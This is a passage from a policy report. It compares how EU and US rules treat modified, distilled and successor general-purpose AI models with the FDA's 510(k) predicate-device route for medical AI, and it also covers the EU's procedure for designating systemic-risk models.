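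Pacchiardi and colleagues don't say how large a distance makes a modified model a new one. They consider this a policy choice, and think regulators may need data on how many modified models each threshold would classify as new. They ran no tests of their own, so the study doesn't show how far ordinary fine-tuning moves a model's profile.

The researchers prefer profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their wide range of abilities, and a comparison of individual answers depends heavily on which benchmarks the tester chooses. However, they acknowledge that profiles would miss a change that only makes a model better at a few specific tasks, such as designing a toxin. Profiles would also miss a model that has become more likely to help with dangerous requests, although the researchers suggest adding such tendencies in future work. A regulator worried about a particular danger could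 compare the models' answers on a benchmark for that subject.

Testing every modified model would be a burden, so the study also considers proxies, such as the money, data or compute used for a modification. The one-third rule relies on such a proxy. The researchers warn that the link between a proxy and a model's behaviour depends on the modification method. For example, low-rank adaptation needs less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added numbers instead of all the original weights. Removing a skill from a model is also much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute may produce a small gain or a large loss.

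The study describes an experiment that could test whether the strength of a modification predicts the distance between a model's old and new profiles, and so could serve as a proxy for it. Researchers would apply one method of modification at different strengths to several models. The study's example is quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Researchers would store the weights of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B at 8, 6 and 4 bits per number. These are small, old models, so the results might not apply to the leading models of 2026.

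The same design could test the one-third rule. Researchers could train models further with a tenth, a third and a half of their original training compute, and measure how much they change each time. This would cost millions of dollars on a leading model, but tests on smaller models would at least show whether a third is a meaningful threshold.

### Substantial modification in two US bills

The AI Act defines a "substantial modification" only for high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses. The term means a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a system can move into a higher class just because someone uses it in a new area. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't fit general-purpose models, which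 have no single intended purpose.

Two US bills from the summer of 2026 apply the idea to models. Both will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has separate rules for which models it covers and when a covered model needs a new report. For coverage, it adds the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training compute, much as California does, and covers a model once the total exceeds 10^26 operations. The example model has used 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so it would be covered only after more than 6.4 × 10^25 further operations, over five times the EU's threshold for modifiers.

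For models it already covers, the bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples include publishing the weights, adding a feature and giving users a new way to fine-tune the model. The developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when deploying the modified model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

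Unlike the one-third rule, this definition covers the publication of a closed model's weights. Publishing the weights doesn't alter them or use any training compute, but the company gives up most of its control over how people use the model. However, the definition doesn't clearly cover further training that makes a model much more capable if the company still offers the model to customers in the same way. The bill is confusing on this point, because its compute rule treats fine-tuning as a type of substantial modification.

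The definition is also somewhat circular. A change is substantial if it requires a risk assessment, but a developer may want to know whether the change is substantial before deciding if it needs an assessment. The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write clearer criteria.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) focuses on what a modified model can do. The bill would require developers to tell the Commerce Secretary within seven days about events such as the theft of a model's weights or the discovery of a serious hacking ability. The Secretary would set thresholds, based on capability or other criteria, that determine which models are covered. The reporting duties would also apply to a company that "substantially modifies a covered model" if the Secretary finds that the change causes the model to meet a threshold.

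A modification that used little compute could therefore count if it added a dangerous ability. But a company can't calculate for itself whether a modification counts, as it can with a compute threshold. The clause on modifiers also applies only to a model that the bill already covers. If a company turned a harmless model into a dangerous one, the Secretary would probably have to designate the new model and treat the company as its developer.

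The table applies the three rules to a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, assuming the model is already in the upper class under each rule.

| Change | EU guidelines | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights | Same model and same class | A substantial modification, which requires a new transparency report | No change, because the developer already has to report incidents |
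| Another company uses 10^23 operations to make the model much better at hacking | Probably no new provider, because the line is 6.7 × 10^25 | Unclear, because the definition concerns deployment | The other company also has to report incidents if the Secretary finds that the change makes the model meet a threshold |
| Another company uses 10^26 operations for general training | The other company becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model | The other company has probably trained a frontier model of its own | Same test as in the row above |

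### Distilled models

A distilled model can behave like its teacher model without containing any of the teacher's weights. Its developer hasn't modified the teacher, so rules about modification don't fit distillation well.

The 70-billion-parameter student learned partly from the outputs of the 400-billion-parameter model, and its own training compute is 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If one company made both models, the EU guidelines support two readings. The Commission defines "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where a model begins and ends, so the student might be part of the teacher's lifecycle and share its class. But the student also had its own large pre-training run, which marks the start of a new model's lifecycle. On the second reading, it is a separate model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

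The second reading fits the compute rules better. The Commission leaves the teacher's training out of the student's total, and there would be little reason to calculate that total if the student automatically had the same class as its teacher.

If a different company trains the student from scratch, the student is clearly a separate model. If the company instead trains an existing open-weight model on the teacher's answers, the one-third rule compares the compute used for that training with the compute originally used to train the open-weight model, and ignores the teacher.

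A behavioural comparison would also require regulators to choose which parent model to compare a new model with. A student model that has learned well from a teacher's outputs may behave much like the teacher and very differently from the open-weight model it started as. Comparing it with the starting model shows how much it has changed, but comparing it with the teacher is more useful for deciding its class. If the teacher is among the most advanced models and the student matches it, the student has high-impact capabilities under the EU's definition, regardless of its compute. Such models are hard to find because their providers don't have to report them on the basis of compute.

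A student model that matches its teacher's abilities may still be less safe. The teacher's developer may filter requests and monitor users, and the student doesn't inherit these protections. If the student learned only from the teacher's answers about maths and programming, it may not have learned to refuse dangerous requests either. A regulator could reasonably put the student in the same class as the teacher without letting the student's developer rely on the teacher's safety assessment.

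### Relying on an earlier model's assessment

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for providers of systemic-risk models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Before releasing a model, a company that signs the Code does a full risk assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the company repeats this process before a significant update. It doesn't have to redo any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

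The Code also makes an allowance for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, restates this clause as a developer might adopt it. METR based the example mainly on the Code but warns that it may differ from it in some respects.

The developer first needs a safe reference model. An earlier model can serve as the reference for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

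1. It was on the market before July 10, 2025, when the safety chapter of the Code came out. A later model qualifies if it has had a full assessment under the Code, its risks were acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. This covers the developer's own models, and other companies' models if the developer has access to their weights and training details.
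3. The developer has no reason to believe, from monitoring or incident reports, that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The second condition would usually stop a company from using a rival's closed model as its reference, even if the company had distilled its own model from the rival's. The first condition is surprisingly easy for older models to meet, since a model released in June 2025 can be a safe reference without a full assessment under the Code if nothing has gone wrong since. A good record in use is some evidence of safety, but weak evidence about rare disasters.

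The developer then has to show that the new model is similar or safer in three respects:

- It doesn't create any materially different ways for the harm to occur.
- Its scores on relevant, up-to-date capability benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, except for a negligible difference that doesn't materially raise the risk. These can be quick, cheap tests.
- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards or a new way of deploying the model, that could materially raise the risk.

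The comparison applies to one risk at a time. For example, a new version might be no better than its parent at biology but much better at hacking. Its developer could rely on the earlier assessment for biological weapons but would need a full assessment for cyberattacks.

For a risk where the new model qualifies, the developer can run lighter tests, use less outside evaluation and monitoring, and write a simpler report. It still has to document its reasons and watch for unexpected behaviour. The Code doesn't require developers to publish summaries of their reports for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a developer was right to call its model similar.

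A reference model can lose its status, for instance if a serious incident reveals a risk that the original assessment missed. Under METR's version, the developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete a full assessment of every model that relied on the old one. That is a long time if the newly discovered risk also affects those models. But the developer's other duties continue in the meantime, and in METR's example it would restrict or withdraw a model whose risks had become unacceptable.

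### Why the choice of test matters

Developers could misuse the clause by choosing tests that hide an improvement. For example, if Claude Opus 4.6 were the reference, a developer that reported only GPQA Diamond scores could present Mythos Preview as a small improvement, even though Anthropic's 2026 system card puts it far ahead on software tasks. The clause requires relevant benchmarks, so to assess the risk of cyberattacks, the developer should use hacking tests, or at least programming tests.

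Resemblance to an earlier model can also increase a developer's duties. METR's example includes a risk tier for models that could give non-experts significant help with chemical or biological weapons. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had decided, as a precaution, that their models might have reached a similar level. Under METR's example, a new model that scores about as well as these models on the relevant biology tests is presumed to be in this tier unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much the model helps people, shows otherwise.

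A developer that wrongly presumes from a comparison that its model is dangerous spends money on unnecessary safeguards, but one that wrongly concludes that its model is as safe as an earlier one may release a dangerous model after too little testing. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence when the comparison would reduce a developer's duties.

### Drift across versions

Many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a developer fully assesses only version 1 of a model and treats each later version as similar if its capability profile is within 0.5 of the previous version's. If each new version moves 0.4 in the same direction, every version passes, but version 6 is 2.0 away from version 1. Medical device regulators have a similar problem with chains of predicate devices.

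The "similarly safe or safer" clause seems designed to prevent this, because a reference released since July 2025 must have had a full assessment. If version 2 had only the lighter assessment, the developer should compare version 3 with version 1. However, a developer might argue that version 2 completed the full process, since the Code allows lighter tests within that process. The AI Office could avoid this dispute by stating that a model assessed by comparison can't become a reference.

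The choice of distance also affects whether a regulator notices drift. Suppose four versions in a row each raise a different one of the four capabilities by 0.4. By the end, the L1 distance from the original is 1.6, but the L∞ distance is still 0.4 because no single capability has changed by more than that. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 partly because successive changes add up in this way, as long as no capability rises and then falls.

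To limit drift, a regulator could add up the L1 distances that a developer reports for each update and require a full assessment when the sum reaches a set amount. Apart from measurement error, the sum is never smaller than the model's true distance from the original. But it may overstate that distance if the model gains and then loses the same ability, so the regulator could let the developer show this by testing the latest version directly against the original.

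Comparing each update directly with the last fully assessed version is the more accurate remedy. The developer has to keep that version available and run new benchmarks on it as the older benchmarks become too easy. This is practical for the developer's own models, and it costs much less than fully assessing every update.

Developers can also test at fixed points rather than wait for a noticeable change. METR suggests lighter tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles. Its other examples of when to test include after each stage of later training, and before a model gets new tools or more staff get access to it. The Code also sets a regular schedule for updating the reports on released models.

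Drift is harder to control when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose one company adds 10^25 operations to the example model and a second company adds another 10^25 to the result. Each addition is less than a third of the compute used for the model being modified, but together they exceed the original threshold of 1.2 × 10^25. The guidelines don't explain how to count such a series. The Commission could count all the training since the last company that accepted a provider's duties, although the second company might not know how much compute the first had used.

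Some models may also keep learning from their users, so they change every day without a new version. For high-risk AI systems that learn this way, the AI Act exempts changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered a similar approach for general-purpose models, but it would require a reliable limit on how much future training could change a model's behaviour. They know of no technique that provides such a limit and doubt that researchers will develop one soon. Until then, a developer could save the last version it fully assessed, regularly compare the current model with it, and switch back if the difference became too large.

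## Medical AI cleared by comparison with an earlier device

Since 1976, US regulators have compared new medical devices with predicates, which are devices already lawfully on sale. The FDA now does this for most medical AI through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer notifies the agency at least 90 days before it starts selling the new device, and names a predicate in the notification.

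About 98% of the devices that need review before sale are reviewed by comparison with an earlier device, according to *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014). The share was similar for AI in 2024, when 159 of the 168 machine-learning devices authorised by the FDA took this route, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025).

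In a 510(k) review, the FDA relies partly on what it already decided about the earlier device, called the predicate. The main alternative is premarket approval, in which the company must show that its device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison.

### The test of substantial equivalence

The FDA's 2014 guidance sets out the test, and DiMe's *510k Decision Making Flowchart* reproduces the agency's diagram of it. It comes down to five questions:

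1. Can this device serve as a predicate? It qualifies if it was on the market before May 28, 1976, if it came through the 510(k) route itself, or if the FDA has moved it out of Class III, the strictest class.
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, they are not equivalent.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? If so, they are equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the devices are not equivalent.
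5. If the questions are the same, are the company's test methods acceptable, and do the results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one?

A device can have the same intended use as its predicate even if the company states different indications for use, such as a different disease or group of patients. The difference creates a new intended use only if it may affect safety or effectiveness and the FDA can't evaluate it adequately by comparing the two devices.

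The fourth question allows large changes in technology. Suppose an old program uses hand-written rules to find broken bones on X-rays, and a new one uses a neural network. For both, the FDA wants to know how many fractures the program misses and how often it raises a false alarm. The company can answer by testing the new program on X-rays with known diagnoses, so the two may still be equivalent. The FDA has cleared several such switches, according to *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get clearance.

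If the FDA finds a device not equivalent because the data are too weak, the company can submit a new 510(k) with better data. But if the device has no predicate, has a new intended use or raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, it goes into Class III. The company then needs premarket approval, unless the device qualifies for the De Novo route.

### Devices without a predicate

The De Novo route is for new types of device with low to moderate risk. The company has to show that its device is safe and effective in its own right. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new classification, often with special controls, which are requirements that later devices of the same type must also meet. The new device can then serve as a predicate. Almarie and colleagues found that the median review in 2024 took 372 days for a De Novo device, compared with 151 days for a 510(k).

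A company that gets the first authorisation for a new type of device can use that device as the predicate for its next one. Artera got a De Novo authorisation in July 2025 for software that predicts the course of prostate cancer. Ten months later, the FDA cleared its breast cancer software by comparison with the prostate product. Competitors can also use the first company's device as a predicate. 3Shape's software for examining scans of teeth relied on Dental Monitoring's De Novo device, according to Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026).

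### From strokes to broken ribs

One De Novo decision can lead to many products, as happened with a family of radiology software. In February 2018 the FDA authorised ContaCT, a program made by Viz.ai that analyses CT scans of the brain and alerts a specialist if it suspects a blocked blood vessel. According to the record in Innolitics' *DEN170073* (2018), the program only sends a notification, and doctors still read the scans as usual. Viz.ai supported its application with a clinical study and real-world evidence that the program could alert specialists sooner. In its announcement, the FDA said that later triage programs with the same imaging use could take the 510(k) route.

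Another company, Aidoc, used ContaCT as the predicate for its BriefCase software and then used BriefCase as the predicate for more products. The table is based on Innolitics' account of the FDA files.

| FDA file | Product | Predicate | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEN170073 | ContaCT | None | New type of device |
| K180647 | BriefCase, for head scans | ContaCT | Scans without contrast dye instead of with it |
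| K190896 | BriefCase, for the neck | BriefCase for head scans | Looks for fractures of the cervical spine |
| K193298 | BriefCase, for the abdomen | BriefCase for head scans | Looks for free gas |
| K202992 | BriefCase, for the chest | BriefCase for head scans | Looks for rib fractures |

All of these programs move urgent scans to the front of the queue. They cover different body parts and conditions, and the FDA handled those differences by asking for new accuracy tests. Innolitics found that the agency repeatedly asked how well the software performed on the new body part, but not whether patients did better.

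The FDA (2023) cleared Viz.ai's Viz AAA under the regulation that the ContaCT decision created. Innolitics lists this as a move from the brain to blood vessels. The FDA (2026) cleared Harrison.ai's Annalise Enterprise under the same regulation, eight years after ContaCT.

### Studies of predicate networks

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) is the best-known study of these networks. The researchers traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021, and recorded each device's task and any recalls. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI. In the longest gaps, the last predicate with an AI component dated from 2001 for radiology and haematology, and from 2008 for cardiovascular devices. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device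 to the next, which the researchers considered a safety concern. However, they found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

Non-AI predicates were still common in 2024. Almarie and colleagues identified 141 different predicates for that year's devices, and 50 of them did not use AI. Only 14 supported more than one new device that year. Most predicates were recent, with a median age of 2.2 years, although they may trace back through earlier comparisons to much older devices.

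In August 2026, Innolitics compared AI devices with their predicates. Of the 1,267 clearances it could compare, at least 85 had a predicate for a different body region. In one case, a company compared a program that measures ovarian follicles with one that outlines the chambers of the heart. At least 35 devices used a different kind of image from their predicate, such as CT instead of ultrasound. Innolitics counted only clear cases, so the true numbers are probably higher, but even if they were twice as high, most devices would still be for the same body region as their predicates.

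Smaller changes also seem to be the norm in intensive care. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* covers 24 AI devices for intensive care with 510(k) clearance and describes typical differences from their predicates as small, such as a new patient group or a better algorithm. BriefCase was one of three exceptions, with predicates for other conditions, body parts and types of image.

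### Changing a cleared device

The FDA usually clears a fixed version of an AI program. If the manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k). The FDA has a shorter procedure for many such changes, the Special 510(k), which accounted for 20 of the 159 clearances in 2024.

Filing a new submission for every update is slow for software that a manufacturer may want to retrain several times a year. Since 2024, FDA guidance has therefore encouraged predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes the updates it intends to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those updates without a new submission.

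For example, a company might plan to use images from new scanners to retrain a program that finds lung nodules. The plan could require any new version the company releases to find at least 90% of the nodules in a fixed test set, with no more false alarms than before. An update that met these conditions would need no new 510(k), but adding pneumonia detection would fall outside the plan.

Few companies have used the plans so far. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of the 168 devices from 2024, or 17%. Innolitics counted 12 among the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, or 14%, so use has apparently not grown much. The plans can cover more than routine retraining. The FDA relied on one to clear an adaptive program by comparison with a fixed one.

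### Reclassifying a whole type of device

The FDA can also change the class of every device of a given type. It may start the process itself or respond to a petition, and it publishes a proposal and takes comments before it decides.

A device belongs in Class II if general rules, such as those on good manufacturing, don't make it reasonably safe and effective, but regulators know enough to write special controls that would. These controls can include performance standards, patient registries and monitoring after sale. To move a type of device down from Class III, the FDA therefore needs evidence that it understands the risks well enough to write such controls. In January 2020 it moved medical image analysers, programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms and some other images, from Class III to Class II.

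Reclassification also creates predicates. Once the FDA moves a device type from Class III to Class II, a new company can compare its product with an existing one instead of going through premarket approval. The FDA can also tighten the rules by requiring premarket approval for some pre-1976 device types that are in Class III but can still use the 510(k) route.

### The petition to exempt radiology software

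In October 2025 the FDA received a petition from Harrison.ai to let some companies skip the comparison. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025) describes the request as a partial exemption for four types of radiology software that detect, diagnose or triage. A manufacturer that already had a 510(k) clearance could have released further products of these types without review, as long as it followed rules on monitoring, transparency and training.

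In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company argues that delay does harm. It cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI helps with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the country, far less than in Europe or Asia-Pacific. It blames regulation for the difference.

RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, pointed out that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones. Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition, and the FDA refused it on April 1, 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the agency's concerns as uneven performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. The fullest account of the agency's reasons is by Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*:

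- One clearance doesn't show that a manufacturer can develop the next product well. The FDA looked at all the devices it had cleared under one product code over several years. It had put every submission on hold at some point, for reasons that included problems with performance tests or their results, and many of these companies had earlier authorisations.
- Skills don't transfer easily between tasks. A program that finds suspicious spots needs different tests from one that scores how suspicious a spot is.
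- Radiologists can't reliably catch the software's mistakes. If a program flags a spot on a mammogram, the doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether it was right.
- Manufacturers would have judged for themselves whether their monitoring plans were adequate, and the petition gave the FDA no way to check.

The agency suggested that companies use change control plans instead. The first reason is the strongest because it comes from the FDA's own files and shows that review finds problems even with experienced companies. It doesn't show how many would have harmed patients.

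### Old evidence and accumulated differences

Critics of the 510(k) route usually object that a device with little evidence behind it can become the predicate for another, which can then become the predicate for a third. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that gaps in evidence spread along this chain. They searched for registered trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They found trials for 34 devices, and only three of these devices were tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Their search relied partly on links in FDA summaries, so it may have missed some trials. They also acknowledge that the FDA has evidence the public can't see.

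There is more evidence on accuracy. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, companies had reported clinical performance studies for half of AI devices when the FDA authorised them. Only 2% of those studies were randomised trials.

Two studies have used recalls, an imperfect measure, to test whether missing evidence leads to worse devices. One of them, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), matched 950 AI devices to recall records and found that 60 had been the subject of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation.

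The link looks weaker in the second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Among 903 devices, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But products that combine software with hardware had many more recalls than software alone, and the gap between devices with and without a study shrank once the researchers accounted for this and other differences. For a typical radiology product of this kind, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap almost completely.

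Neither study tested whether devices inherit faults from their predicates. Two studies in JAMA tested this for medical devices in general and found more recalls among devices whose predicates had been recalled, according to Citeline's *Recall Chances Higher For 510(k) Devices With Recalled Predicates, Studies Show*. This fits the criticism, although a device and its predicate may share a manufacturer or a design that would have caused problems anyway.

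The FDA replies that it requires more evidence when a new device differs more from the earlier one in ways that matter for safety. The BriefCase family partly supports this, since Aidoc had to show that its software was accurate on each new body part. But the later products still relied on the assumption, carried over from earlier devices, that a faster alert is useful. Viz.ai had evidence that ContaCT alerted specialists sooner, which matters for a stroke because treatment is urgent. A faster alert probably matters much less for a broken rib.

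The other half of the criticism is that small differences add up, as they can across versions of a general-purpose model. Innolitics openly recommends taking advantage of this. It scores the distance between a device and its predicate from 0 to 100, and advises clients whose device scores above 65 to expect the De Novo route or seek two successive clearances instead. For example, if a planned product scores 70 against the nearest predicate, the company could first build a product halfway between them. Each step might then score about 35, which Innolitics considers low enough for a simple 510(k). Bunkerhill moved in this way from measuring calcium in the coronary arteries to measuring it in the aortic valve, and then in the mitral valve.

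Two steps can be safer than one if the FDA checks performance at each and the company gains experience in between. But the test compares a device only with its chosen predicate, so no step requires a comparison with the first device in the chain. The FDA could ask for that comparison when the intended benefit has changed along the way. Lee and colleagues suggest another remedy, a clearance that lapses unless the company supplies confirming data within a set time. This would help with missing evidence however long the chain was.

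### Foundation models and the need for an intended use

Some new radiology products contain foundation models, but the FDA can still compare them with earlier devices if they have a narrow use. In September 2026 DeepHealth announced a 510(k) clearance for a program built on a foundation model, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The program finds and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, so the FDA could judge it on that task, regardless of what else the underlying model might be able to do.

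Generative AI is harder to compare with an earlier device, because a program that writes text can make many different kinds of statement. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had granted a Breakthrough Device Designation to First Read, which drafts the text of chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). In November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same status for a similar product. The designation gives a company closer contact with reviewers and faster attention, but it doesn't allow the company to sell the product. If drafting a report counts as a new intended use, the first such product will need the De Novo route, and the special controls set for it will then apply to later products of the same type.

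A general-purpose model sold as a chatbot would be much harder to clear this way, because the second question of the test is about intended use and the model doesn't have a fixed one. Its maker could offer a very broad description, such as "answers medical questions", but then equivalence would mean little, because two chatbots could both fit that description even if only one was reliable on drug doses. A mild version of this problem already exists. According to *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), companies usually don't provide information on how well devices with a general indication perform specific clinical tasks.

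Other parts of the system would be easier to borrow. Each clearance names its predicate in a public file, so outsiders can trace and dispute a chain like BriefCase's. Regulators of general-purpose models could require the same record whenever a developer relies on an earlier model's assessment. They could also base the comparison on a particular risk, such as biological weapons, instead of intended use, as the EU's Code of Practice does in its test of whether a new model is similarly safe. Change control plans would be harder to borrow. A test set of lung nodules can show whether a nodule finder still works after an update, but no test set covers everything a general-purpose model might do after further training.

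## Designating a model and contesting the decision in the European Union

Under a presumption in Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can enter the EU's systemic-risk class before any official has looked at it. The Commission has to make a decision only if the provider objects or fails to report the model, or if the Commission wants to add a model that the presumption doesn't cover. The FDA, by contrast, compares a new medical device with its predicate before the manufacturer can sell it.

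### Notifying the Commission

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it.

Read literally, the rule covers any model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute was used to train it. The European Commission interprets it more narrowly in its 2025 guidelines. For now, a provider has to notify the Commission only if its model's training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP, or if it has modified another company's high-impact model using more than a third of the original training compute.

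The notice can be short. It should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider made the estimate.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission as required, the Commission can still designate the model, and the heavier duties then apply from the day the model met the condition. The Commission can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

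### What a provider can argue

A provider that wants to keep its model out of the class has to send its arguments with the notification. It can argue that the model won't match the most advanced models, and so lacks high-impact capabilities. Or it can accept that the model has these capabilities but argue that, exceptionally, it presents no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics".

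Providers will probably find it very difficult to argue that a highly capable model presents no systemic risk. The Commission won't accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason, because it thinks the provider must still keep assessing and reducing the risks. On the Commission's reading of the Act, even a model with near-perfect guardrails therefore remains classified as a model with systemic risk. The guidelines give no example of a characteristic that would be enough to change this.

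An argument about capabilities needs evidence of what the model can do, or will be able to do. Since the notice may be due before training starts, the Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark results as well as actual ones. A company could make a forecast by training several small models, plotting their scores against their compute, and extending the curve to the size of the planned model. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe:

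- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the amount of training data, and how the company selected and processed it
- the training methods
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- the tools the model will use, and its context length (how much text it can take in at once)

The burden of proof is on the provider. Its arguments must be well supported and must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a close case will probably go against the provider. The Commission will compare the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. It will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, and whether that much compute suggests a leading model.

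The guidelines don't specify which benchmarks to use or how far behind the leaders a model has to be. The scoring method of Hobbhahn and colleagues would supply both, but it is still a proposal.

### The Commission's answer

Before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. The provider can also see the file on its case, except for other companies' secrets. The Commission must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

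Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a provider's arguments. Sending arguments doesn't suspend the heavier duties, so even a provider with a good case has to assess and reduce the model's risks while it waits.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the class on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it finds out that the Commission relied on seriously incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it can also designate the model later on other grounds.

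### A weak model above the threshold

Suppose a company plans to train the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example for 84 days and estimates that this will take 3.6 × 10^25 operations. It completes the estimate on March 1, 2027, so it has to notify the Commission by March 15. With the notice, it sends a forecast that the model will score 45% on a software benchmark on which the leading models score about 75%.

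Training starts on April 1 and runs at a steady rate. The model passes 10^25 operations on April 24, and the heavier duties apply from then on. If the Commission accepts the company's arguments on June 30, the company will have had those duties for more than nine weeks.

The company has a fairly good case. Its model's training compute is 3.6 times the threshold, which counts against it, but Grok 4 took about 14 times as much compute to train as the company's model. The 30-point gap is also much larger than the forecast's likely error. If the forecast were 72%, the company would probably lose, because a forecast can easily be wrong by three points.

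The company might then use reinforcement learning to make the model better at programming. If its score rose to 74%, the main fact behind the Commission's decision would no longer be true, and the company would have to notify the Commission again.

### A strong model below the threshold

The 70-billion-parameter model that learned partly from the larger model's outputs has a training compute of 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so its provider doesn't have to notify the Commission. Suppose the model still matches the best models on most benchmarks.

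The legal position of a model that has high-impact capabilities but has not been designated is unclear. Article 51 classifies every model with such capabilities as having systemic risk, and the guidelines make the duties begin as soon as a model meets that condition. The provider may therefore have the heavier duties without having to tell anyone about the model, though in practice probably little would happen until the Commission designated it.

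The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. According to Holistic AI's *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must agree, under the rules reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. After informing the board of member states' representatives, the AI Office can then ask the provider for information and test the model.

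Oddly, the paragraph of Article 52 on designation mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. An alert that the small model matches the leading models would fall under the other ground. The omission probably makes little difference, since the Commission could read such an alert and then act on its own initiative.

To designate a model, the Commission must consider the seven criteria listed in Holistic AI's *Annex XIII*. The table applies these criteria to the small model, using invented user numbers.

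| Criterion | The small model | Does it favour designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 70 billion | No, if the leading models are much larger |
| Quality or size of the training data | 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of them from a stronger model | Perhaps, because of the quality |
| Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy | 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | Text only | Unclear |
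| Benchmarks and other evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | Matches the leaders | Yes |
| Reach in the EU market | 12,000 registered business users | Yes, because the Annex presumes a high impact from 10,000 |
| Number of registered end users | 3 million | Probably, but the Annex gives no figure |

The Annex doesn't specify how the Commission should weigh these criteria. For this model, benchmark results should probably count most because they are the most direct evidence of what it can do.

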